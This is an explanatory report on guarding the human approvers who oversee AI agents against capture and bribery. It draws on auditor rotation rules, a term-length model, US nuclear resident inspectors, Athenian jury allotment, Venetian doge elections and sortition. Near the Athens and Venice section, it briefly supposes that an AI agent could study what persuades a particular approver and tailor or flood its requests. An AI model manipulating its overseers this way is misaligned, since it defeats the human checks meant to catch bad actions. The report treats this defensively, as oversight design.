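The finding on switching rests on only 494 observations, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The preferences are estimates, and another Korean study, by Lee and colleagues in 2024, found more opinion shopping under forced rotation than when companies could choose freely. Still, the result is a reason for caution about guaranteed terms, because protecting an approver from dismissal helps if her boss wants her to be more lenient but does harm if she is already lenient.

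### Auditors for online platforms and AI companies

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, no firm may audit the same large online platform or search engine for more than ten consecutive years. The Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company is meeting its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks that its recommendation algorithms create. The audit firm must not have sold the company related services other than audits in the previous 12 months.

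The first platforms came under these duties in August 2023, so the cap will not force any of them to change audit firms before 2033. Article 37 sets no limit for the individual who leads the audit, although rotating individuals is cheaper than rotating firms and EU law requires both for company accounts.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The White House announced the deadline on 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

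No published rule appears to require an AI developer to change its auditor, or the person leading the audit, after a set time. The closest rule is in EU medical device law, which also covers AI software sold as a device. Under that law, a lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

There are probably too few qualified firms for AI developers to change auditors often. Auditing the most advanced models takes people who can test them, and groups with that experience, such as the non-profit METR, are small and already work with more than one developer. The big accounting firms have the staff, but some have business ties to the developers. PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT to other companies.

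Even in the market for ordinary audits, 72% of the companies in Federsel's data that changed firms went from one of the four largest (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to another. With fewer candidates and six very large clients, a rule requiring a new firm every few years might mostly move the same auditors from one client to another.

Changing the lead auditor within a firm is more practical for now. It may also do more good for AI companies than it did for American accounts, because no public body yet inspects AI auditors as the Oversight Board inspects accountants. In this respect AI auditing resembles the Chinese provinces with weak enforcement, where changing the lead auditor helped most. Developers could prepare for later changes of firm by copying another EU rule for company accounts, which requires the outgoing firm to give its successor access to all relevant information about the client.

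## Setting the length of a term

Canada once made its banks change audit firms every two years, while the European Union lets companies keep theirs for ten, so audit rules don't give one right length. A term has to last long enough for an approver to learn the work, and it should end before somebody captures her, or soon after. A small model shows how these aims conflict and how much a company loses by choosing badly.

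### Learning against capture

Suppose a new approver reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−t/a) of full competence after *t* years, where e is about 2.718 and a larger *a* means slower learning. If *a* is half a year, she reaches 63% of full competence after six months, 86% after a year and 95% after 18 months. Some jobs take about that long to learn. Inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant, according to a 1983 audit described in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997).

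Suppose also that capture arrives at a constant rate of λ (lambda) a year, so the chance that she is still independent after *t* years is e^(−λt). At λ = 0.1, about one approver in ten succumbs in her first year. At λ = 0.3, it is about one in four. If a captured approver is worth nothing, the average value of a term of *T* years is

V(T) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−t/a)) e^(−λt) dt

A value of 1 would mean a fully competent and independent approver on every day of the term. The integral works out to

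V(T) = (1/T) × [(1 − e^(−λT))/λ − (1 − e^(−(λ + 1/a)T))/(λ + 1/a)]

With *a* at half a year, the formula gives these values:

| Term | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1 year | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 3.5 years | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 5 years | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 7 years | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 10 years | 0.58 | 0.27 |

The best term is about 3.5 years at the lower rate of capture (λ = 0.1) and about 2 years at the higher one (λ = 0.3). At the lower rate, any term from two to six years comes within about 5% of the best value, and at the higher rate the same is true from about 1.3 to 3.1 years. A company that can't tell which rate applies could choose two and a half years and lose less than 2% of the best value either way.

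When the term is much longer than the learning time, the company loses about a/T of the value to learning and about λT/2 to capture. The total loss is smallest when the two are equal, so the best term is approximately T = √(2a/λ). This gives 3.2 years and 1.8 years for the two capture rates, slightly less than the exact answers. Because of the square root, the best term halves only if capture becomes four times as common.

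Nobody has measured λ for people who approve AI actions, and 0.1 and 0.3 are only illustrations. A small company can't measure its own rate. The wholesaler has three approvers, so at λ = 0.1 it would have about three captures in ten years, and it might not notice them. An industry body that pooled cases from hundreds of companies might get a better estimate, though it would still miss any captures that stayed hidden.

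The answer also shifts with the assumptions:

- A captured approver may do harm. If she does as much damage as a good approver does good, the best term at λ = 0.1 falls from about 3.5 years to about 2.3.
- Replacements take time to find. If the post stands empty for six months between holders, the best term at λ = 0.1 rises to about 4.6 years.
- The model assumes that every successor starts out independent, which is wrong if she inherits a captured assistant.
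- The model also assumes that she starts out knowing nothing, which is too harsh on the wholesaler's three-month turns. A finance director who hands over in April and returns in October will remember most of the job.

Habit, which seems to have dulled Florida's restaurant inspectors by their second visit, is harder to accommodate. If an approver stays attentive for ten weeks on average, λ is about 5 and the best term is about three and a half months. Even that term is worth only 0.10, because hardly anyone in the post would be both competent and attentive. No length of term will solve this problem, so a company that has it has to find ways of keeping the same person alert, such as planting requests with known errors.

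### What people do in their last term

In the model, an approver behaves the same way in her last year as in her first. But an approver who can't be reappointed has no reason to please whoever makes appointments, and she also has one less reason to do the job well. The best evidence comes from politicians, because the law often determines which term is their last.

Brazilian mayors may serve at most two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can seek re-election. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how towns chosen by lottery spent federal money. Using the early audits, Ferraz and Finan (2011) found in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than mayors who could not.

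In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) repeated the comparison with all 2,197 audits from 2003 to 2015, using GPT-4 to extract the findings from about 185,000 pages. Re-election still seemed to reduce corruption, but by less, and the effect was statistically significant on only one of three measures. The effect appeared in 2003–2004, was close to zero from 2005 to 2012, and was large again from 2013 to 2015.

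Prosecutions may explain part of this. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, and the likelihood then fell for those elected in 2012. A mayor who thinks he could be prosecuted after leaving office has a reason to stay honest whether or not he can run again. If that is right, a company that bans reappointment could make up for much of what it loses by reviewing an approver's decisions after her term and keeping the power to penalize her for them.

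Comparing first-term and second-term mayors has a weakness, because the second group has won twice and may be better at politics or stealing. SIEPR's *State elections policy choices and accountability* describes research by Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall that avoids this problem by following the same American state legislators over time. They collected more than 780,000 bills introduced over 30 years in states that let legislators serve at least three terms. Once legislators could no longer run for re-election, they sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes, compared with colleagues who still could. Their positions on the issues barely changed. Sponsoring fewer bills may do little harm, but it would be a problem if approvers started missing requests.

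Legislators who cannot run again also have less reason to favour the people who elected them. Aidt and Shvets (2011) found that such legislators in seven US states brought less state money to their districts. A similar change in an approver would be a gain if she had been favouring the people she was supposed to check.

A company therefore has to consider who would decide on reappointment. Brazilian voters lose money when a mayor steals, and their power to re-elect him gives him a reason not to. But the leadership whose releases OpenAI's safety advisers assess also decides whether to renew the advisers' terms. The Brazilian result supports renewable terms only when someone independent decides on renewal.

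Renewal also lets an organization keep its good people. Dahis and colleagues recount that early research found American governors taxed and spent more when they couldn't run again, but that the effect weakened and even reversed in data up to the mid-1990s. One explanation is that many states had moved from one-term to two-term limits, so voters could keep competent governors for a second term. A company could similarly limit approvers to two eighteen-month terms, with an outside reviewer deciding whether each approver gets the second.

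### Long single terms, staggered ends and cooling-off periods

Another option is to give people one long term. The Comptroller General, who heads the US Congress's audit agency, serves a single 15-year term, long enough to outlast any president. This is much too long in the model, where its value at λ = 0.1 is about 0.49, nearly a third below the best. Such a long term makes sense only if capture is rare, perhaps because the work is public and many people watch it. An approver who decides on payments that nobody else sees lacks that protection.

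A ban on reappointment can go with a term of any length. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights used to serve renewable six-year terms, so their reappointment depended on renomination by a government that might be a defendant in the court. Since 2010 each judge has served a single nine-year term. The longer term partly makes up for the experience the court loses by not reappointing judges.

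If terms are staggered, people leave one at a time. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president can normally fill only two seats in four years. The wholesaler could likewise give its three payment approvers three-year terms, with one ending each year. On a newcomer's first day, the other two would be at 86% and 98% of full competence by the model's figures. If all three started together, nobody would know the job at first. With staggered terms, a supplier that had captured all three would also lose one within a year.

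A cooling-off period delays a checker's move to the party being checked. Under the American accounting law of 2002, an audit firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. The auditor may still take the job, but the audit firm then loses the client, so it has a reason to discourage such moves. A similar one-year rule at Anthropic's trust would have applied to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the trust to the company in August 2026. But a cooling-off period also makes a post less attractive, which matters when few people are qualified for it.

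### Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to balance most of these considerations. Since 1978 it has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants to watch operations every day, check the operator's claims and respond first when something goes wrong. When Congress asked for a report on the programme in 1980, it worried that daily contact with plant staff would make inspectors lose their objectivity. The NRC responded in part by limiting how long an inspector could stay at one plant.

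The limit has changed several times:

| When | Longest stay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving house had become expensive and inspectors were quitting |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Auditors warned that forced moves drove out experienced people |
| 1988 | 5 years | Fresh eyes, and experienced inspectors for other offices |
| By 2013 | 7 years | An earlier trial of seven years was meant to save moving costs |
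| 2026, at nuclear fuel facilities | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

The auditors behind the 1984 change, from Congress's General Accounting Office, used reasoning similar to the model's. If an inspector takes one or two years to learn a plant and must leave after three to five, the inspector is fully effective for only a short time. The NRC returned to a five-year limit in 1988. In 1997 Callan, then the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners that the limit appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective. He cited past experience but gave no measurements of objectivity, so it is hard to know how much the limit helped.

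The limit may have had no effect on many inspectors, because they left before it applied. In November 1997 the average resident inspector had been at the same plant for 1.4 years, and the average senior resident inspector for 2.1 years. That year 39 inspectors, about 22%, left the programme, compared with 11% three years earlier. The NRC sometimes sent trainees to plants before they had finished qualifying. At that rate of turnover, inexperience was probably a bigger danger than inspectors growing too close to the operator.

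Recruitment was still the main worry in June 2025, when Commissioner Christopher Hanson voted to extend the limit from seven years to ten. Hanson (2025) argued that forced moves made the posts hard to fill and keep filled. President Trump dismissed him the next day, four years before his fixed term was due to end. In September the commission told its staff to let inspectors telework full time for up to three years at the end of a tour, to spare them unnecessary moves (NRC, 2025). A change notice then raised the maximum from seven years to ten for inspectors at fuel facilities and added guidance on their objectivity (NRC, 2026).

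Ten years is a long term by the model's standards. With a learning time of half a year, it would be the best term only if about one inspector in a hundred succumbed each year. Vacancies favor longer terms, because a plant with no inspector is worse off than one with a slightly complacent inspector. But even if each vacancy took a year to fill, ten years would still be too long at a rate of about three in a hundred.

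The NRC has other safeguards that may make a long stay less risky. Its manual *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires every resident inspector to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers must watch each inspector at work at least once a year, where practicable, and record in the annual review whether the inspector is still objective. Plants must also have at least two resident inspectors, as Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* notes. But the commission has reduced routine inspection, and an inspector's blind spots matter more when fewer other inspectors visit. Its changes since 2025, including an overhaul it adopted in March 2026, cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), which cites improved performance by the plants.

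The stay limit has always applied to a single plant, and the manual doesn't limit an inspector's total time in the job. A resident inspector can move from plant to plant for her whole career, keeping her knowledge of reactors while leaving behind the friends she made at each one. A company could likewise move approvers between groups of suppliers or between teams of AI agents.

A company could also rotate its approvers more cheaply than the NRC rotates its resident inspectors. In 1983 the agency estimated that an inspector lost about $7,700 on average by moving house, and that kind of cost helped push the limit up. An approver who works at a screen can change posts without moving, so a company has less reason for a ten-year term. The comparison is loose, though, because resident inspectors mostly observe and report, while an approver can stop an action before it happens.

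### Government evaluators inside AI companies

Members of the US Congress want to do something similar for AI. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The evaluators would resemble resident inspectors, and the secretary would have the sign-off authority. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

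*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, does not mention how long an evaluator could stay at one company. This may matter more than it does at nuclear plants, because AI companies can offer an evaluator far more money than the government pays. As with Anthropic's trustees, limiting an evaluator's stay would not remove the hope of a job at the company. A cooling-off period would make such a job less tempting, but it could also deter the few people able to do the evaluations.

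Knowledge also goes out of date faster in AI. A reactor changes little in five years, while an AI company may replace its best model several times in one year. An evaluator who has been at the company for six years will know the staff and the testing software well, but much of what she learned about the early models will be useless. That weakens the case for a term as long as the nuclear inspectors'.

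If an evaluator needs about as long to learn a company as an inspector needs to learn a plant, a stay of two to three years would be a reasonable first guess. She could then move to another company and remain an evaluator, but she would know the first company's secrets, and its few rivals would be eager to learn them. This problem is much smaller for a nuclear inspector who spends a week at another plant. Congress would have to decide what knowledge an evaluator may take from one company to the next before it could set a sensible limit on her stay.

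## Drawing by lot so that nobody can buy the choice: Athens and Venice

Term limits and rotas decide when an approver leaves, but they don't stop somebody from installing a friendly approver or bribing a new one as soon as her name is known. Athens and Venice used lots to guard against both. In the fourth century BC, Athens drew its jurors by lot on the morning of the trial. From 1268 to 1797, Venice combined lots with votes to elect its head of state, the doge.

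### How Athenians bought juries

An Athenian jury usually had 201 citizens for a private dispute and 501 for a public case. According to Lanni's *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury* (2026), the city drew a pool of 6,000 potential jurors every year, probably from volunteers aged 30 or over, and needed 1,500 to 2,000 of them on each of about 200 court days. Jurors earned three obols a day, which by the later fourth century was at most a third of a labourer's wage.

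In Athens in the fifth century BC, officials took jurors in order of arrival until the benches were full. A litigant who knew where his case would be heard could have sent his friends to queue early. Aristotle names Anytus, a general on trial for losing the outpost of Pylos, as the first man to bribe a jury.

Athens then tried drawing lots for groups of jurors. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria* (Carawan, 2015) reconstructs a system from the 390s in which each juror belonged to a lettered section, and a daily draw sent whole sections to one court or another. Jurors soon got round it by joining several sections, which gave them more chances of reaching a case where somebody was paying. A character in a comedy by Aristophanes jokes that regular jurors are keen to enrol under many letters.

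### One juror's morning

The *Constitution of the Athenians*, which scholars attribute to Aristotle or his pupils, describes the jury system Athens had by about 330 BC. Suppose Diodoros of Phrearrhioi, whose bronze ticket survives, turns up for jury service. His ticket carries his name, his home district and the letter of his section, one of ten. He goes to the entrance for his tribe, one of the ten into which Athens divided its citizens, and drops the ticket into the chest for his section.

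A servant shakes the chest and a magistrate draws one ticket. The ticket's owner becomes the ticket-hanger, who must slot all the section's tickets into a column of the allotment machine. Choosing the ticket-hanger by lot prevents the same man from doing the job every day and learning to rig the result.

In the 1930s the archaeologist Sterling Dow recognized that some marble blocks with rows of notches were allotment machines, as Demont (2010) recounts in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*. Historians had long taken the Greek word for the machine, *kleroterion*, to mean a room. Each machine Aristotle describes had five columns, one per section, so each row held five tickets. A tube at the side held black and white dice, which an official released one at a time. A white die meant that all five men in the row served that day, and a black die meant that they went home.

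If the city needed 2,000 jurors and 4,000 men came, each tribe would use its two machines to choose 200. Each machine would hold 200 tickets in 40 rows, and the official would load 20 white dice and 20 black ones into it. If a litigant had bribed Diodoros the night before, there would be an even chance that Diodoros was not chosen and the money was wasted.

Diodoros gets a white die. He then draws a counter from a vase, and the letter on it tells him his court. He shows the counter to the magistrate, who puts his ticket in that court's chest. Aristotle says this second draw is meant to prevent anyone from gathering the jurors of his choice in one court. An attendant then hands Diodoros a staff in the colour painted over the door of his court. If he tried to slip into another court where a friend was on trial, the colour of his staff would show that he didn't belong there.

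When the courts are full, another lot assigns the presiding magistrates to them, so a magistrate cannot promise a litigant anything in advance. Each magistrate then draws lots to choose the jurors who will run the water clock that times the speeches and those who will count the votes. Each juror gets two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem and one with a solid stem. He hides the stems with his hand as he drops one ballot in the urn for valid votes, so a briber cannot check whether he got the vote he paid for.

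### Which draws mattered

Drawing jurors by lot made a verdict much more expensive to buy, as a rough calculation shows. If 40% of jurors would side with a guilty man without a bribe, he has about 200 of 501 votes and needs 251. If he knows who the jurors are, he has to bribe 51 of those who would vote against him. If the lot has yet to pick them from the pool of 6,000, he has to bribe about 600 such men to have an even chance, because only about one in twelve will end up on his jury.

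One draw would have been enough to prevent bribery. Carawan counts three or four layers of random selection and finds that they seem redundant, and Dow was puzzled that the Athenian allotment machines had five columns when ten would have been faster. Some historians attribute the repetition to ritual. Carawan thinks the section letters mixed men from different parts of the country, so the first layer had more to do with regional balance than with bribery.

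The second draw does look useful, though, if the first might have been rigged. Five dishonest ticket-hangers could have put their accomplices in the same rows, so that a few lucky dice would let in a large bloc, but the counters would then have scattered the bloc among several courts. The magistrate also controlled the dice, while each juror drew his own counter, so fixing a jury would have meant corrupting both steps.

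Lang (1994), in *Life, Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora*, claims that the lot, the size of the juries and the random assignment of cases ruled out bribery. Nobody can check this, because Athens left no count of attempted bribes. The clearest recorded failure involved minor offices, for which each district once drew its own candidates. A draw among a few dozen neighbours is easy to rig, and the districts sold the posts, so Athens moved most of these draws up to the level of the tribe.

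### Ten rounds to choose a doge

Venice had a different problem. The doge served for life, and the leading families feared that one of them would turn the office into a hereditary monarchy. The voters were the roughly 480 noblemen aged 30 or over on the Great Council. From 1268 they chose a doge in ten rounds, in which a lot cut down the group of electors and a vote then built it up again:

| Round | Who acts | Result | Approvals needed |
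|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great Council, by lot | 30 men | |
| 2 | The 30, by lot | 9 | |
| 3 | The 9, by vote | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | The 40, by lot | 12 | |
| 5 | The 12, by vote | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | The 25, by lot | 9 | |
| 7 | The 9, by vote | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | The 45, by lot | 11 | |
| 9 | The 11, by vote | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | The 41, by vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

No group could include two members of the same family. The Venetians also isolated the electors from outsiders to guard against fraud and bribes, as Molinari (2020) describes in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*.

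Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, analysed the election procedure as if it were a computer security protocol. They assumed two factions, each loyal to one candidate. In a voting round, a faction with enough approvals fills as many of the new places as it can with its own men. If neither faction has enough, they share the places in proportion.

On these assumptions, the nine men left after round 2 largely settle the election. A faction with seven of the nine always wins, and one with two or fewer always loses. With three, four, five or six, its chances are about 20%, 39%, 61% and 80%. From these figures one can work out how likely a briber's candidate is to win, if the briber has to buy his supporters before the first draw:

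| Share of voters backing the briber's candidate | Simple majority vote | Venetian procedure | Drawing one ballot from an urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 25% | 0% | 12% | 25% |
| 40% | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% | 60% |
| 75% | 100% | 88% | 75% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Under majority vote, a briber who reaches 51% of the voters is certain to win, while in Venice he would need about 77% for a nine-in-ten chance. But a briber with only a quarter of the voters, who would be sure to lose a majority vote, has some chance in Venice. Which risk is worse depends on how many people a briber can realistically reach. The comparison also leaves out the lot's biggest benefit, which is that nobody knew the final 41 in advance. If everyone had known them, 25 bribes would have been enough.

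The thresholds also protected minorities. Once the smaller faction had about 29% of the voters, the two sides would more likely than not reach a stage where neither could fill the places alone and they had to negotiate.

Venice didn't need all ten rounds. Mowbray and Gollmann designed a version with seven, with groups alternating between 9 and 45 members, and found that it changed a minority's chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They suspect that the first two draws were separate because it is hard to mix 480 balls properly in an urn. The rest of the complexity may have been security theatre, a display meant to reassure people. The long ritual let the nobles show one another that they took the choice seriously and would accept the result, which mattered when other Italian cities were falling into civil war.

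### How the families adapted

The lot helped keep any single family from taking over, but it did not open the office to many new families. The 75 doges elected under the procedure had only 44 surnames, and 70 came from families that already sat on the Great Council in 1297, when Venice made it much harder for new families to join. The lot was also not the only reason dynasties did not form, because sons had stopped succeeding their fathers two centuries before the procedure was introduced, after Venice forbade doges to appoint a co-ruler.

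Ambitious nobles focused on the steps that still involved human choice. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an outsider, had 17 approvals out of 41 in one ballot and 26 in the next. His supporters had allegedly backed a candidate nobody wanted, to draw others towards Foscari, and then all switched to him at once. The trick depended on voting on candidates one at a time, and Venice later changed to voting on all of them together. Foscari stayed in office for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

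The drawing of lots was another weak point. At first a nobleman drew the balls. In 1328 Venice gave the job to a boy, the first one a certain official met after praying at St Mark's on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a family could have trained a boy and sent him to the right spot at the right moment. They have no evidence that anyone did, but the same risk exists whenever outsiders know how and where the person or program that draws the lots will be chosen.

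Votes for lesser offices were for sale too. By the eighteenth century, Venice's poor nobles, known as *barnabotti*, were notorious for selling theirs. *Broglio*, the Venetian name for canvassing, is still an Italian word for electoral fraud.

A complicated mixture of lots and votes can also be unfair from the start. Genoa adopted one in 1528 to give 28 groups of nobles equal representation. In *Much ado about nothing*, Molinari simulated it with data on the nobility of the time and found it heavily biased. A company can simulate its own scheme in the same way before using it.

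### What a lot takes out of a decision

The political theorist Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that a lottery is valuable because it keeps reasons out of a choice. An owner who picks his head of personnel by drawing names from a hat can't favor his cousin, but he can't favor the most capable candidate either. Stone therefore recommends lots when bad reasons are the greater worry, or when no good reasons remain for choosing between the candidates.

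In *The Political Potential of Sortition* (2008), Oliver Dowlen calls the draw a "blind break", a step in the process that involves no human judgment. People still decide beforehand who goes into the draw, and whoever is drawn still decides what to do afterwards. Corruption can therefore move to before or after the draw, as it did in the Athenian districts and in Foscari's election.

Suppose the best candidate is worth 1, the average member of the pool is worth *m*, and a corrupt appointment is worth nothing. If the person making the appointment is corrupt with probability *p*, and otherwise finds the best candidate, an appointment is worth 1 − *p* on average and a random draw is worth *m*. The draw is better when *p* is greater than 1 − *m*.

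If the wholesaler has six trained bookkeepers who are on average 90% as good as the best of them, it should draw its payment approver by lot from the six once the risk of a corrupt appointment passes 10%. A random employee might be only 10% as good as the best candidate at approving changes to the payment software, so drawing from all the staff would make sense only if the appointment was almost certain to be corrupt.

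### Why Athens elected its generals

Athenians seem to have reasoned in a similar way. They filled several hundred offices a year by lot, including inspectors of markets and roads, but elected their generals, the treasurer of the military funds and the superintendent of the springs. Aristotle's *Politics* describes the democratic rule as filling every office by lot except those that need experience and skill. Military officers could serve any number of times, but a citizen could hold most other posts only once. Pericles won re-election as general fifteen times.

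Athens elected its generals rather than drawing them by lot, so voters could still choose them for bad reasons. Aristotle complains of a period when Athenians chose generals for their family's standing, and inexperienced commanders repeatedly lost two or three thousand men on an expedition. As a safeguard, the city voted ten times a year on whether the generals were doing their duty. A general who lost the vote went on trial and returned to his post if acquitted.

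Selection by lot also needed safeguards. Most officials chosen this way worked in boards of ten, which limited the damage one incompetent official could do. They were examined before taking office, but those chosen for the highest posts were asked about their parents, taxes and military service, not their ability. After their term, auditors checked their accounts, and an official convicted of taking bribes had to repay ten times the amount. Jurors were not audited, Lanni notes, so the secret ballot that protected them from bribers also meant they never had to explain a bad verdict.

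### Draw late and decide at once

Athens drew its jurors only hours before the verdict, and litigants first saw them in the courtroom. A company can choose approvers in a similar way. After the agent files its complete request and the system locks it, a draw picks the approver, who decides before starting any other work. A supplier who wants a false invoice paid has no time to find the approver and offer a bribe.

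A briber can still pay people before the draw. If the wholesaler draws from its six bookkeepers, three bribes give him an even chance of having bribed the one chosen, whereas the guilty man in Athens needed about 600. A late draw therefore does little to stop advance bribery unless the company has many people to draw from.

Athens and Venice offer no direct evidence about AI agents. An agent may have no money for bribes, but it can learn what persuades a particular approver and write its request to suit her. Locking the request before the draw prevents that, though the agent can still exploit habits that all the approvers share. An agent also works far faster than an Athenian litigant and could send a dozen extra messages in a single minute between the draw and the decision. The approver should therefore see nothing from it except the locked request until she has decided.

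Late draws have a drawback when a decision needs study. Athenian jurors could start without preparation because the two sides had to explain everything in timed speeches, but an engineer who must approve a change to payment software may need two days to read it. In that case the Venetian precaution is more useful: the company draws the approver in advance, keeps the name from the requester, and passes any questions and answers through a written record.

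## Choosing who can be drawn, and drawing them in public

The wholesaler could draw its payment approver from its six bookkeepers or from all thirty employees. The bookkeepers know what a false invoice looks like, but they all work for the finance director. Drawing from the whole staff makes bribery harder, but it could give the job to a forklift driver who has never read an invoice. Which pool is better depends mostly on what the approver has to decide.

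### Ordinary people and narrow questions

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg argues that choosing ordinary citizens by lot (sortition) for government roles protects them from pressures that officials face. Nobody can use money or connections to influence who gets the job. A citizen who serves for only a week has no political career that a company could help or harm, so the company has to use cash or threats, which are easier to police than hints of a future job. Citizens also lack the blind spots that career politicians share.

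Bagg thinks citizens lose these advantages when they have to write laws. A housing law competes for money with a schools law, so nobody can judge either one alone, and learning to judge them together takes years. Citizens who served for years would form factions and build careers like other politicians. Those who served briefly would depend on staff to set the agenda, pick the experts and write the summaries, so lobbyists would try to capture the staff.

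He would rather have citizens check particular decisions. Service on his "citizen oversight jury" would be compulsory and last a few weeks at most. The jury would answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials favoured a company when they awarded a defence contract. Lawmakers would set the standard of proof beforehand. Advocates would argue each side, so the jurors would not have to rely on a supposedly neutral official for their information. They would only have to decide whether the contract was corrupt, which is easier than deciding what the army should buy.

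Alexander Guerrero and Hélène Landemore would go much further and replace elected legislators with citizens chosen by lot. In Bagg's account, they argue that voters can't follow most issues, so elected politicians can serve the rich on issues that get little press coverage, and that a legislature drawn by lot would look and think more like the population. Guerrero proposes a separate body for each issue, so that members have time to learn it. Bagg replies that somebody would still have to decide which issues get a body and how to divide the money, and would do so out of public view.

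Other critics share this worry. Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick expect legislators chosen by lot to start trading favours, and Lachlan Umbers expects interest groups to target the staff. Cristina Lafont doubts that choosing people by lot can do much for democracies in crisis. By contrast, *Bagg* (2022), on the website Equality by Lot, calls the limited role Bagg gives citizens elitist.

Bagg's biggest concern about his proposal is that another body with a veto could block useful reforms. He also has no test of an oversight jury to cite, so he relies on reasoning, history and the record of ordinary trial juries.

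Most requests from a company's AI agents look like Bagg's narrow cases. Whether to pay a $60,000 invoice is a yes-or-no question, and the company can write down the standard: an order exists, the warehouse received the goods, and the bank details match the ones on file. Any of the thirty employees could probably learn to apply it in a day. Whether to close one warehouse and open another is an open-ended question, because the answer depends on what else the company could do with the money. The agent that drew up the plan also chose which alternatives to show, so it has the kind of influence Bagg fears from legislative staff.

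Even a narrow request may have no opponent, unlike the cases Bagg's juries hear. An employee facing dismissal will argue his own side, but there may be nobody to argue against paying an invoice. The company could ask a second agent to look for reasons to refuse, but an agent running on the same model may miss the same things.

The other difference is that employees have careers inside the company. A supplier can offer a forklift driver little except cash, but the owner can promote or sack him.

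### How citizens' assemblies fill their seats

Citizens' assemblies are the best-known modern attempt to draw members from the general public. The members study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. More than 40 organizations in over 25 countries run these assemblies, according to *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024).

People can decline to take part, so organizers typically invite thousands of randomly chosen households, and usually only a few people in every hundred accept. Those who do tend to be better educated than the population as a whole, so the organizers set quotas for traits such as sex, age, education and region, and pick a panel that meets them. They can't fill a quota for every combination of traits, because two sexes, five age groups, four levels of education and eight regions make 320 combinations, more than most assemblies have seats.

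The older way to meet quotas was to fill seats one at a time, starting with the group that had the fewest volunteers per seat. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that such methods don't guarantee a volunteer any minimum chance of selection. In 2021, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published an alternative in *Nature*. Their algorithm holds a lottery among many complete panels that each meet the quotas, and it sets each panel's odds so that the volunteers' chances are as equal as the quotas allow.

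Suppose eight people volunteer for a panel of two. The quotas require one person from the city and one from the country, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The only pairs that fit are a city graduate with the country non-graduate, or the city non-graduate with the country graduate.

| Volunteers | Chance if the scarcest group goes first | Chance under the 2021 approach |
|---|---|---|
| 5 city graduates | 10% each | 17% each |
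| 1 country non-graduate | 50% | 83% |
| 1 city non-graduate | 50% | 17% |
| 1 country graduate | 50% | 17% |

The newer method raises the lowest chance of being drawn from 10% to 17%. To do so, it has to give the country non-graduate an 83% chance, because none of the five city graduates can serve without him.

### Volunteers who lie and members who drop out

That 83% chance gives volunteers a reason to lie. Suppose a sixth city graduate had volunteered instead of the country non-graduate. None of the six could be on a valid panel. If one of them claimed to be a country non-graduate, her chance would rise from zero to 83%, or to 99% if the pool had 99 honest city graduates. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) show in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that a volunteer who guesses which traits the pool lacks can raise her chance to 100%.

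Their remedy is a measure of equality that takes into account very high chances of selection as well as very low ones. In the example, limiting the country non-graduate's chance to 67% would lower each city graduate's from 17% to 13%, so protecting against liars makes the draw somewhat less fair. A company can avoid most of this problem by taking traits such as department and length of service from its personnel records, provided the agents can't edit them.

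Giving people equal chances also doesn't determine which panels can be drawn, since many different lotteries can give each person the same chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) therefore proposes the most random lottery (the one with the highest entropy) that the quotas permit. This is equivalent to drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas. That would take too long for a real assembly, so the paper supplies a faster algorithm. Organizers then have to justify only their quotas, because the quotas determine the rest of the lottery.

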